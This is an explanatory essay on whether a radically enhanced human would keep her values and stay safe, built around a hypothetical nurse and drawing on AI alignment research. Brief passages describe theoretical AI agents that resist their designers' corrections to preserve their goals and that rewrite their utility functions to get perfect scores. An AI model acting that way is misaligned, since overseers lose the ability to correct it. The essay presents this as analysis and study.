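# Would a Human Stay Safe and Keep Their Values After Radical Cognitive Enhancement?

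## What is being asked, and what enhancement means

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a person's mental abilities above what they would otherwise have been. Coffee does this slightly and briefly. Radical enhancement, which nobody has yet undergone, would take a person well beyond the range of human abilities so far. Philosophers have asked for decades what such a person would be like, and people who worry about artificial intelligence have since taken up the question. The question here is whether someone who changed that much would still care about the same things, and whether everyone else would be safe around them.

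Suppose a nurse called Joan is kind and keeps her word, and her friends have come to rely on her over twenty years. She is the named guardian of one friend's children and has power of attorney over another's savings. Joan then has a treatment that makes her far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. A year later she is still good company at dinner, but she sees where her friends' arguments are going before they do, and they can follow perhaps the first third of her explanation when she makes a decision. Should her friends leave these arrangements in place?

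Joan's friends know a lot about what she was like before her enhancement. They have seen her tired, and they have seen her tell the truth when she could have lied without consequence. But they saw all of this when she had ordinary abilities and lived among people who could more or less check what she was doing.

### Three questions about Joan

"Can we still trust her?" combines three questions. The first is whether Joan keeps her values. Value stability is the persistence of what someone ultimately cares about through changes in ability or circumstances. The second is whether she is safe for other people. A person is aligned, in a sense borrowed from work on AI, if she still cares about others after gaining abilities they lack, and acts within limits they could accept. The third is whether Joan before the treatment, fully informed and after careful thought, would approve of what she has become.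 Reflective endorsement is the earlier self's considered approval of a change in her values.

Whether a person stays safe and whether they keep their values are separate questions, and they can easily have different answers. People seldom separate them, probably because in the best case the answer to both is yes. Suppose that Joan always believed in protecting people from their own bad decisions, and that as a nurse she acted on this by hiding a patient's cigarettes. She could become dangerous without any change in her values if the treatment left this belief alone but gave her the ability to talk a government into nearly anything.

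Or suppose she loses interest in people and devotes herself to number theory. Her values have changed, and the old Joan would be appalled. The children need another guardian, but she is not a danger to anyone.

Endorsement is also separate from stability and safety. Suppose the old Joan never thought about farm animals, while the new Joan cares a great deal about them because she understands much better what a pig's life is like. The old Joan, taken through the reasons, agrees that she had been wrong. Her values have changed, but this isn't value drift, meaning a change that the earlier self would not endorse on reflection. The old Joan's approval would not make the new Joan safe if she started burning down farms. A person can also keep a value she never wanted. If Joan was ashamed of despising her brother's family and hoped a wiser version of herself would get over it, a treatment that preserved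 the contempt would keep her values stable but deny her the change she hoped for.

Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, gives a harder case. A benevolent human made super-rational might become an anti-natalist, someone who thinks it wrong to bring new people into the world, and might conclude that the annihilation of humanity is the morally best outcome. Danaher counts this as corruption by the enhancement process. But she could equally have kept her hatred of suffering and followed it further than anyone had before. She would be unsafe either way, so we can judge her safety without settling whether her values changed.

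Kindness, then, may be the wrong trait to look for. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* (2026), an online essay about this problem, argued that a growing mind that stays kind but has no specific commitment to the people who already exist could slide into some form of utilitarianism, the family of views on which the right act is whatever produces the most wellbeing overall. On almost any such view, the commenter thought, the atoms that existing people are made of could be put to better use. The essay's author replied that killing people isn't particularly kind and that such a mind probably wouldn't do it. Neither has evidence, but the commenter's advice to look for someone who has kept promises to her own disadvantage, without expecting a reward, is sensible whoever is right. Joan's friends may have more reason to rely on her record of keeping her word than on her warmth.

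The test of endorsement is also hard to apply. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) adopts the philosopher David Lewis's view that your values are exactly the things you would want to desire if you knew them fully at first hand and thought about them as clearly as you could. Bostrom infers that some values of radically enhanced people may already be ours, though we can't yet appreciate them. But the old Joan can't have full first-hand knowledge of a life she lacks the brainpower to imagine. Someone has to say on her behalf what she would have thought, and the person best placed to do that is the new Joan, whose judgement is in doubt.

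### What counts as enhancement

Definitions of cognitive enhancement differ mostly in how much they include. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Converging Cognitive Enhancements* (2006) defines it as the amplification or extension of the mind's core capacities. Bostrom and Roache's *Smart Policy* (2009) adds that the improved information processing may take place inside or outside the head. Its main example is education, but it also counts meditation, caffeine, the World Wide Web and peer-reviewed journals.

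*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) defines human enhancement more narrowly, as a technological intervention that either improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond the normal or gives the person a capability that normal people don't have. A drug that restores a stroke patient's memory is therapy. Some interventions are both therapy and enhancement, such as a vaccine, which protects health by giving people an immunity they don't normally have. The paper also separates enhancements from mere tools. A calculator is a tool because it does the multiplication for you without making you any better at it.

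The definition of enhancement matters for Joan because it determines how many test cases there are to learn from. The wide definition includes anybody who can read, which gives billions of cases, while the narrow one gives very few, none of them radical. The useful distinction is between capacity changes, which alter what a brain can do, and cultural changes, which alter what people learn, believe and practise while their brains stay the same in kind. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, tsvibt (the pen name of a researcher who works on raising human intelligence) distinguishes changes to the brain itself from "mental and social software", such as the practice of mathematical proof or the culture of a productive research group. Schooling is a cultural change and Joan's treatment is a capacity change, and it's an open question how much the history of cultural change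 can teach anyone about capacity change.

Enhancements also differ in breadth. Bostrom and Roache report that memory tricks can improve performance on specific memorisation tasks by more than 1,000% but do little elsewhere, whereas drugs typically improved performance on a test task by 10 to 20% but affected every task that drew on the same faculty. Joan's enhancement would combine gains as large as those from memory tricks with the breadth of a drug, which nothing available in 2009 came close to doing.

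### Intelligence, memory, speed and architecture

Capacity changes come in four kinds, and a real treatment would probably mix them.

A gain in *intelligence* makes someone better at solving unfamiliar problems. With such a gain, Joan could read a theorem that specialists have failed for years to prove and see why it must be true. A gain in *memory* might let her read every book in the Library of Congress with perfect recollection and understanding, which Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* gives as an example of something humanly impossible.

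*Speed* enhancement means that Joan has the same thoughts in the same order, but sooner. Neurons can only go so fast, so large gains would probably require a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its thinking and behaviour. At a thousand times normal speed, she would live through a year in about nine hours.

An *architectural* change alters which parts the brain has and how they connect. One method that tsvibt describes would place electrodes in several areas of a brain and wire those areas to each other. Another would wire together the brains of two people. Existing implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and tsvibt guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million. Adding a new sense, such as infrared vision, would also be an architectural change.

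The four probably don't all affect values in the same way. If Joan only remembers more, she still has the feelings she had, though she may find it harder to let go of an insult. If she gets new tissue or new wiring, it's less clear that the parts of her brain that make her care about people would keep working as before.

### How far "far more intelligent" is

Of the four, only intelligence has a widely used scale. Test designers set the intelligence quotient, or IQ, so that the average score is 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, is 15. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115, and higher scores quickly become rare.

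| Standard deviations above the average | IQ | People at or above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | about 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 145 | about 1 in 740 |
| 4 | 160 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 5 | 175 | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| 6 | 190 | about 1 in 10^9 |
| 7 | 205 | about 1 in 10^12 |

The curve predicts that about eight of the eight billion people alive are at six standard deviations. It predicts nobody at seven, and probably nobody in all of history, since only about a hundred billion people have ever lived. tsvibt sets the goal for what he calls strong amplification at seven. He stops there because changing the process that creates humans carries many downside risks and he sees no need to go further.

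These figures are somewhat doubtful. No test can measure an IQ of 205, because there is nobody to calibrate it on, so the number extends a curve that fits well in the middle. The scale also ranks people rather than measuring how much ability they have, so a person at 200 isn't twice as clever as a person at 100. IQ has no bearing on whether someone keeps promises, and Bostrom and Roache, like tsvibt, call it an imperfect measure even of the general ability they care about.

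### Who raised the question

Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits, took up the subject early. In *Superintelligences' motivation*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) asked readers to consider an "autopotent" mind, one with complete knowledge of its own workings and complete power to rewire them. By 2006 Sandberg and Bostrom described cognitive enhancement as a major topic in bioethics, where the worries were mostly about safety, fairness and access. Writers on AI became interested in enhancement as an alternative to building superintelligent machines. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create entities more intelligent than humans, and he called the route that runs through people and their tools, instead of through independent machines, Intelligence Amplification. Some who fear that machine minds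 will turn out hostile now see enhanced humans as the safer way to greater intelligence. *New cause area* (2026) urges donors to fund human enhancement for this reason, though even tsvibt, who favours enhancement, has set out reasons why it might make the danger from AI worse.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the idea its usual name, augmentation. One question in the book is how to make sure that a mind much more capable than ours has motives we can live with. One could try to write the motives down, build a system with very modest goals, or give it a procedure for working out what people would want after long reflection. Augmentation avoids that work by starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, most obviously a human one, and raising its abilities. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014) describes enhancing human biological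 cognition first as perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence. Bostrom thought smarter humans would build superintelligent machines sooner, and he didn't think enhancement would let people keep up with them, but he judged it better on balance for more competent people to oversee the transition.

The word "already" is the weak point. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, says that emulated brains would probably have human desires, "at least at the start". Danaher adds that augmentation may exaggerate a person's existing flaws, so one might welcome it for Florence Nightingale but be horrified by it for Hitler. A member of the reading group objected that even a decent person could go wrong, since brain injuries are known to change character dramatically and extra abilities might also upset mental control.

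Injury takes things away, however, while enhancement is supposed to add them. In *Transhumanist Values* Bostrom argues that a person can survive much larger additions than subtractions, so long as most of her memories, activities and feelings remain. Education, for example, can transform someone's intellectual life, and nobody thinks the original person is gone. This is a reasonable point about identity. But Joan's friends may be quite sure that she is still Joan without knowing whether they can trust her, because people often become untrustworthy while remaining themselves.

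The most confident case for trusting an enhanced human comes from *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligent AI. It describes humans as "pre-aligned" because the smartest have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else, and augmented humans would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions. It expects no major problem as long as they start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution, though it grants that worry about a power grab is entirely reasonable. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues that typical people are bad at holding on to their values when newly powerful, but expects their values to become more stable as they get better at observing their own minds, which enhancement could help them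 do.

Much depends on how large a change each describes. *If Anyone Builds It* calls the enhancement modest, which it is compared with a superintelligent machine. But the people it describes are one or two steps above Einstein and the mathematician John von Neumann, beyond the range of intelligence anyone has observed in humans. Very clever people appear to be about as decent as others, and that may well hold a step or two further up. It isn't direct evidence about Joan, though, and it is even less relevant if her treatment changed her architecture.

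### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has had Joan's treatment, so nobody can compare such a person before and after. Imagining the effects is a poor substitute. Bostrom suggests in *Transhumanist Values* that we may be as badly placed to imagine a radically enhanced person's concerns as chimpanzees are to imagine human ambitions and philosophies. We therefore have to rely on evidence from cases that resemble Joan's in some respects and differ in others.

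Theorists can work out whether an agent with clear goals and the power to rewrite itself would choose to keep those goals, but people's goals are seldom clear. Evolution has already enlarged the human brain over millions of years, and genetic studies show which other traits tend to accompany intelligence. Researchers can study living people of exceptional ability or memory, but most were born that way and can't be compared with an earlier, ordinary self. Patients whose brains have changed through injury, implants or drugs allow that comparison, but their changes mostly come from damage or from the treatment of disease.

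In the past, whole populations have come to think and value differently while having the same kind of brain. Psychologists have given volunteers small amounts of power over others, usually for an hour or so in a laboratory, and tested ways of making people behave more morally. Research on brain emulation bears most directly on speed and drastic redesign, but no one has yet emulated a human brain.

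## Whether a mind that changes itself keeps its goals

Most theoretical work on this question is about machines, because a program can in principle rewrite itself, while people can so far make only crude changes to their own brains. But the best-known reason to expect Joan's values to survive her treatment comes from this work, and it is that she wouldn't agree to the treatment if she expected to lose them.

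### Gandhi and the pill

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost every sufficiently advanced AI system would protect its goals from modification. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the steps more simply. He defines an intelligent system as anything that picks the actions most likely to achieve some goal. Changing its own software or hardware is one of the actions it can choose, and it matters more than most because it affects everything the system does afterwards. If a change lets the system learn faster, it will pursue its goal better from then on. If a change subtly alters the goal, the system will spend the rest of its existence on something that is pointless or worse by its present goal. Because it must judge a change before making it, it can judge only by the goal it already has, so it will accept the faster learning and refuse the new goal. Omohundro gives the example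 of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to want to burn them, after which it works against its original goal.

Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an article on a site about AI alignment, applies the same reasoning to a person. In its example, Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be murdered, so he refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. He expects that he would commit murders after taking it, and he now thinks this would be bad, even though his later self would be pleased with the results. The article predicts that a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist, would likewise refuse to become something that didn't want paperclips, so the argument applies to bad goals as well as good ones.

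Omohundro allows some exceptions. A system's goal might refer to the system's own stored goals, or the system might save space by deleting parts of its goals that it never expects to use, but he thinks both are unlikely. He finds a third case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, more interesting. An agent in a conflict can gain by giving itself a real desire to punish anyone who harms it, even at a cost to itself, and letting its opponents see this desire. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses an AI that changes what it wants so that it can resist blackmail. A commenter on a post by erratio on the online forum LessWrong gives a friendlier example. Alex paints well but cares only about good music, while Beth composes well but cares only about good paintings. If they swapped values, each would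 get more of what they originally wanted.

These cases are less odd for a person than for a chess program. If Joan could edit her own motives, she might make herself merciless towards anyone who threatened the children in her care. Even if she did it for the children's sake, her friends would have to deal with a merciless person.

### When the argument works

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument into mathematics to find out when it fails. At each step an agent in their model acts on the world and also picks what it will be like at the next step. It can change its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, or its utility function, which is its way of scoring outcomes. The agent tries to maximise a total of the form

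s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃ + …

where each score s lies between 0 and 1, and so does the discount factor γ, which gives later scores less weight. The total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

What happens depends on whose utility function produces the scores, and on whether the agent realises that a modified self will act differently.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects to act by | Result |
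|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The values it will have then | Either its present or its future policy | Rewrites its values |
| Ignorant | Its present values | Its present policy | May modify itself badly by accident |
| Realistic | Its present values | The policy it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

The hedonistic agent can reach the maximum at once by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome a score of 1. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that plays chess by typing its moves. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that resets its utility function. A hedonistic agent enters the command and then has no reason to play well. In the worst case, its only goal is to stay switched on and keep getting perfect scores. A realistic agent doesn't use the command, because it still scores the future by games won and predicts that a later self that accepted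 any move would win fewer of them.

Hibbard had already proved a version of this in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains from the change. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition. Their realistic agent can choose arbitrarily between equally good options, yet it will make only changes that are harmless by its original values. It can still make useful changes, such as speeding up its own computation.

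People reason in all three ways. Suppose the clinic warns Joan that she may stop caring about her friends, but adds that she won't mind afterwards. If she finds this reassuring, she is reasoning like the hedonistic agent. If she thinks only of how much better a guardian she could be with a better brain, and assumes she'd still want to be one, she is reasoning like the ignorant agent. To be realistic, she has to ask what the new woman would do with the children, and judge the answer by what she cares about today. People often don't do this. They emigrate, go to university and have children knowing that it will change what matters to them, and often partly because they expect to be glad afterwards.

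The theorem is also limited in scope. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original values, since those values are what such agents optimise. They also assume that the agent knows what each modification would do to it. And preserving a goal is good only if the goal is good. A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct their mistakes, and an agent whose values should improve as it learns may turn itself into one that doesn't learn. Joan's change of heart about pigs was welcome, but she could not have had it if she had preserved her goals perfectly.

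### People don't have utility functions

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) points out that human psychology has hundreds of drives and doesn't run on utility functions. In one of his examples of how badly people can misread themselves, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. In fact Fred hates Steve, and his explanation is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If a clinic asked Fred which of his values to protect during enhancement, he would presumably mention justice and leave out the hatred, which might then survive the treatment intact.

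Omohundro expects AI systems to deal with this by working out their goals and writing them down. He thinks they'll be pushed to do so because inconsistent preferences waste effort. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive round in circles and never be better off. Joan might feel a similar pressure as she grew cleverer. She is loyal to her friends but also thinks that every child matters equally, and she has never had to decide which comes first. Deciding would arguably change her values, even if she felt she had only discovered what they were.

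Gandhi also knows what his pill does. He would have taken it if he had been told it cured headaches. Joan would have, at best, trial results from people who had changed less than she was about to. A realistic agent that can't tell whether an upgrade will alter its goals has a reason to refuse it. So the argument for goal preservation may imply that careful people will refuse enhancement, and that people who don't much mind becoming someone else will be overrepresented among the volunteers.

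### When the things you care about turn out not to exist

Even if Joan knows what she values, learning more about the world could make it unclear what that value refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes this problem for an agent that defines its goal in terms of one ontology, or model of what exists, and then adopts a better one. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent still cares about temperature, but it can no longer tell which states of the world meet its goal.

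de Blanc's solution is to translate. For each state in the new model, the agent finds the old state or states that it most resembles and gives it their score. A good translation lets either model predict what the other would predict, both about the effects of actions and about what the agent will see. de Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions and then discovers that there are five. A simple search program found a translation that matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones. The agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, which is what most of us would have told it to do. But a corridor with five positions is very like one with four. de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it isn't computationally feasible for large models.

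He adds that humans face ontological crises too, and Dai (2012), in *Ontological crisis in humans*, argues that we haven't resolved ours. Our everyday model of the world contains the self, other people and what Dai calls dumb matter, and our values take these as their inputs. We treat pain as a property attached to a person, and we can be selfish by treating one person in the model differently from the rest. Physics contains no such objects. Dai compares us to a robot that collects loose change around the house until a prankster upgrades its world-model to particle physics, and it can't find any coins and crashes. He thinks we've avoided the same failure by keeping the old model and consulting physics only when we need it, so we've never had to decide which patterns of particles make up a pain or a person.

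People arguably get through such changes all the time. LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild her goals. Dai thinks this is a mild case, because a world with people and matter but no gods is still very similar to the one she believed in. A commenter on his post said that learning about atoms had never made it hard to eat apples. Another reported that they lost the belief that the universe has meaning, were miserable for about two weeks, and then came to love life.

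These replies are fairly convincing about people with ordinary brains, because such people keep seeing faces and caring when someone cries, whatever they come to believe. If Joan only learned a lot of physics, her friends wouldn't need to worry much. The replies are less convincing if the treatment changes how she perceives people. Dai also doubts that our trick of keeping the old model would work for minds that have many copies or that merge into groups. If there were five Joans, it isn't obvious which of them would have to keep her promise to her friend about the children, and the old Joan never had an opinion about that.

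### A hundred small steps

So far we have considered one change at a time. A radical enhancement might involve many, and small risks add up. Suppose Joan's treatment has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of corrupting her values. The chance that they all go well is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If someone examines her after each step, and catches and reverses 90% of the errors, the chance of lasting corruption falls to 0.1% per step, and the chance of getting through all 100 rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%. These inputs are invented, since nobody knows the real risk per step. But the benefit comes from the checks rather than from dividing the treatment into steps, because 100 unchecked steps are as risky as a single operation with a 63% chance of corrupting her values.

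Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that each step carries the same risk however the earlier ones went. If that assumption is wrong, Joan's chances could be better than the calculation suggests. For example, one treatment in a hundred might rest on a mistake about the brain and do damage at every step, while the other ninety-nine never do any. Each step would still have a 1% chance of going wrong, but 99% of patients would come through unharmed.

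Systematic drift is more worrying. Suppose each step shifts Joan's values by an amount too small for any check to detect. If the shifts go in random directions, they partly cancel out, and after 100 steps she will typically be about ten times as far from her old values as a single step would take her. If they all go in the same direction, so that each step leaves her slightly less patient with slower people, she will be a hundred times as far away and will have passed every check. Comparing her with how she was last month won't reveal this. Her friends would have to compare her with how she was before the first step, and they may not remember that very exactly.

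The checks may also get worse as she gets smarter. If they catch 90% of errors in the first fifty steps but none in the last fifty, because her examiners can no longer follow her, her chance of getting through all hundred steps falls from 90% to about 58%.

An online essay, *human intelligence may be alignment-limited*, suggests that a kind of goal drift already limits how far human minds can develop. On this view, high intelligence requires a long childhood, in which a mind develops its abilities but also drifts from the goals evolution gave it. Beyond some point, the harm from this drift outweighs the benefit of the extra ability. The author speculates that safe places with plenty of food would then have longer childhoods, cleverer people, lower birth rates and more obsessive hobbyists. The author tentatively notes that this resembles some rich countries, but low birth rates have many other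 possible explanations. The author also rejects the main rival theory, that harmful mutations limit intelligence, because very clever people have such varied minds. That is weak evidence, since many different mutations could be limiting many different kinds of mind.

The larger problem is that this drift is measured from what evolution favoured, not from the person's own values. Someone who would rather do number theory than have children has drifted in this sense, but she may be doing exactly what she has always wanted. Even if the hypothesis is true, we learn little from it about whether Joan would drift from her own values.

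### How much a small error matters

The calculation counts any corruption as failure. But friends tolerate a lot of change in each other, so we should ask how large an error has to be before it matters. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines an argument that almost any error might be disastrous.

The idea that value is fragile comes from Yudkowsky. He argues that a future shaped by everything people care about except their dislike of boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. Carlsmith finds the closest thing to a formal argument for this in "extremal Goodhart", a version of the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once you optimise hard for it. Two ways of scoring outcomes may agree closely over the options people ordinarily face, but a very powerful optimiser searches a far larger space for the highest score, and there the two may disagree.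 For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in the world isn't the best player. In the worst case, the outcome that scores highest on a slightly wrong measure is no better on the right one than an outcome picked at random.

Carlsmith observes that this argument applies to humans as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content with futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless, such as endlessly repeated bliss or life in a simulation. Classical utilitarians agree about most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who want only as little suffering as possible, but given unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share stops in the middle of a city and then separate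 towards opposite ends of the map. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so two such people want different futures even if their characters are identical.

Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the hope that people would agree if they thought for long enough, which he calls a strong and convenient empirical claim. He compares it with Nate Soares's prediction that the first artificial minds will be messy collections of parts whose eventual goals depend on how they happen to resolve their internal conflicts. Human minds seem rather similar. Yudkowsky thinks that when someone's values drift while she thinks about them, nothing corrects her the way the world corrects someone with a false belief about bridges.

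The suspicion can extend to your own later self. You might read a book or fall in love and never have quite the same values again. The argument's extreme conclusion is that the future is safe only if the person you are at this moment takes control of it.

Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and he offers it partly as a reason to doubt the premises. He thinks a great many humans, given such power, would do far better than a paperclip maximizer. He also cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples involve very particular kinds of small difference. Removing boredom entirely, for example, is a strange way for values to be slightly off. A commenter added that if people with different values were always a threat, ordinary population growth should alarm each of us, because it adds so many of them.

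The argument is frightening largely because it assumes one agent controls everything. Joan's friends already disagree with her about many things, and they get along because none of them can impose their view on the rest. If the new Joan is a little less patient, that error is a nuisance as long as people can still refuse her, but it might matter a great deal if nobody can stop her. So how much drift her friends can tolerate depends on how much power she will have, and a treatment as strong as hers might give her a lot.

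### Whether errors correct themselves

What happens to existing errors also matters a great deal. Suppose each step of Joan's treatment adds one unit of error to her values. If she also repairs a tenth of her existing error at each step, the total never exceeds ten units. If she repairs nothing, it reaches 100 units after 100 steps. If her existing error distorts her judgement enough to grow by 5% at each step, the total after 100 steps is about 2,600 units. Small differences in how a mind handles its existing errors can therefore matter more than how fast new ones arise.

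People who work on AI call the favourable case a "basin of attraction", like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom wherever you release it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that there is a broad basin around corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He reasoned that an AI that only roughly understands what its overseer wants will still realise that she would like its understanding to improve. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Dai replies that the overseer's own values may be distorted, so the argument works only if there is a basin around those values too.

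Dai distinguishes two kinds of distortion. A person may give too much weight to the ideology of her time, or she may have faulty preferences about how her other preferences change. For example, she may have no interest in hearing arguments against her moral beliefs, or she may surround herself with advisers who agree with her, as powerful people often do. Dai also worries that people will be careless in new situations, including when they choose how to modify themselves. The second kind of distortion is worse for Joan, because once she stops listening to arguments, every other error she has is likely to stay. She may get over being too fond of her own friends if she still likes a good argument.

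A commenter guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others. He thought it is harder to be wrong about general principles of learning than about particular moral questions, so a mind that keeps looking for mistakes in its own reasoning might remove errors faster than it adds them, if it starts close enough and is careful. Dai doubted that people would be this careful. He generously estimated that three people in the world were working full-time on how we should reflect on values to prepare for powerful AI.

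Nobody has shown that the basin exists. But the exchange suggests that, before the treatment, Joan's friends should look at times when she was wrong about something that mattered to her, and ask whether she found out and whether she let other people tell her.

### What Joan would want if she thought faster

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposes that a superintelligent machine should try to do what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, to the extent that our wishes would then agree. The proposal resembles ideal-adviser theories in philosophy, which hold that what is good for you is what a better-informed version of yourself would want for you.

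The simplest part of the proposal is knowing more. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. It seems fair to say that Fred wants box B, since he would ask for it if he knew. Yudkowsky uses "thinking faster" to include thinking better with more neurons, so the proposal already involves an imaginary enhanced Fred. Being more the person he wished he were means leaving out his hatred of Steve, which Fred would disown. Growing up together matters because people who develop alone in a padded cell don't become who they would have been around others.

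Yudkowsky gives three ways a forecast of what an enhanced person would want can go wrong. *Spread* means that the person might end up wanting any of several things, depending on chance. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the enhanced self's wishes to the present self. At a short distance, the present self would agree on hearing the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need years of education and argument before the wish seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

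The clinic would make Joan cleverer and then ask what she wants, instead of forecasting what she would want if she were cleverer. But if that forecast has a lot of spread, the treated Joan is only one of many people the old Joan might have become, and she will be as sure of herself as any of the others would have been. A machine that met this much uncertainty is meant to leave the question open or shut itself down, but Joan would have no such safeguard and would go home to her children. Yudkowsky also admits that different starting definitions of what people want might lead to different end points, each satisfactory by its own standards. Dai thinks that settling what to value would take a breakthrough in understanding how to reflect on such questions, one convincing enough that everybody ended up accepting it.

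Yudkowsky has two pieces of advice that would be useful to Joan's friends even if nobody ever builds the machine. The first is that in everyday life we shouldn't claim to act on a friend's deeper wishes unless the friend would readily agree, because we are bad at guessing those wishes and too fond of running other people's lives. If the new Joan says her friends would want something if they understood it, but they have heard her out and still don't want it, their refusal should settle the matter.

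The other is that a distant self deserves more trust when it tells us not to do something than when it tells us to do something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our vastly more advanced descendants will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. By the same reasoning, if Joan warns her friend not to put his savings into some scheme, he should probably listen even if he can't understand why, but he shouldn't sell his house and give her the money for reasons he can't understand.

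## When a change of values is growth and when it is loss

Joan has reasons to want some of her values to change, including her indifference to pigs and her contempt for her brother's family. So she needs a way to tell growth from loss.

The old Joan may object to a change only because she doesn't yet understand it, and the new Joan's judgement is also in doubt. Much of the philosophical argument about radical enhancement is over which Joan should decide whether the change is growth or loss.

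### Agar's case for the earlier self

The philosopher Nicholas Agar gives it to the earlier one. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepts moderate enhancement and rejects radical enhancement. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) quotes his definition of moderate enhancement as improving abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for humans. Einstein's intellect and Usain Bolt's sprinting are roughly at the limit of the human range, and Joan's treatment clearly goes beyond it.

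Agar illustrates the danger with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens turn sleeping humans into "pod people". Pod people have no troubling emotions, don't miss them, and want above all to convert everyone else. Davies (2016), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, separates two claims Agar makes about them. The first is that being a pod person isn't objectively bad, since pod people are satisfied with their lives. The second is that it would still be a mistake for a human to become one, even if she knew she'd be glad afterwards.

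Agar expects radical cognitive enhancement to have a similar but milder effect. If only one partner in a couple is enhanced, that partner will come to find their shared pastimes too simple, and the relationship will become more like one between an adult and a child. If both are enhanced, he thinks their new interests will probably diverge. Good intentions beforehand may not help. Joan could sincerely swear to her friends that she'll never drop them, but she will care less about that oath once she is enhanced.

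Agar also worries about how enhancement would affect the things people do. He borrows Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between the external goods of an activity, such as prize money in chess, and its internal goods, which come from the activity itself. A player with a chess computer in her head might win more prizes but lose the experience of slowly getting good at the game. Joan's patients would presumably do better if she could diagnose them at a glance. But part of what she values in nursing may be working out, over a long night, what is wrong with a frightened person, and she would lose that. According to Danaher (2014), in *Should we bet on radical enhancement?*, Agar thinks we are right not to be interested in what radically enhanced people do, because we can't accurately imagine doing it.

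His last argument is that enhancement has no natural end. If it is prudent to enhance yourself once, it will probably be prudent to do it again. Children also leave behind most of what they care about, but they reach adulthood, a long period in which people's values are fairly stable. Someone who kept enhancing herself would never reach a similar period of stability.

### How much of Agar's case survives

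Agar makes a factual claim, that enhanced people would stop caring about what they care about now, and an evaluative claim, that this gives us a reason to refuse enhancement.

The factual part of Agar's argument is weak. In a critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer repeatedly complains that the second book's psychology is speculative. The reviewer adds that if our descendants are brilliant enough to find our mathematics boring, they should be able to find harder mathematics. That seems right, but the same reply is less comforting when applied to friendship, because it would mean finding cleverer friends, which is what Agar fears.

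Davies has better objections. A music lover who lost interest in Bach would probably still love music, so a couple who share that love have some reason to expect to keep sharing it. Very intelligent people already enjoy simple things, as long as they have something else to do as well, and many pleasures, such as food, sex, sport and travel, don't depend much on intelligence. Agar compares the gap between an enhanced and an unenhanced partner to the one dementia creates, but Davies points out that many relationships survive dementia, though much altered. He admits the comparison is imperfect. A person with dementia needs a carer, which gives the other partner a reason to stay, and may not notice how wide the gap has become, whereas Joan's friends would.

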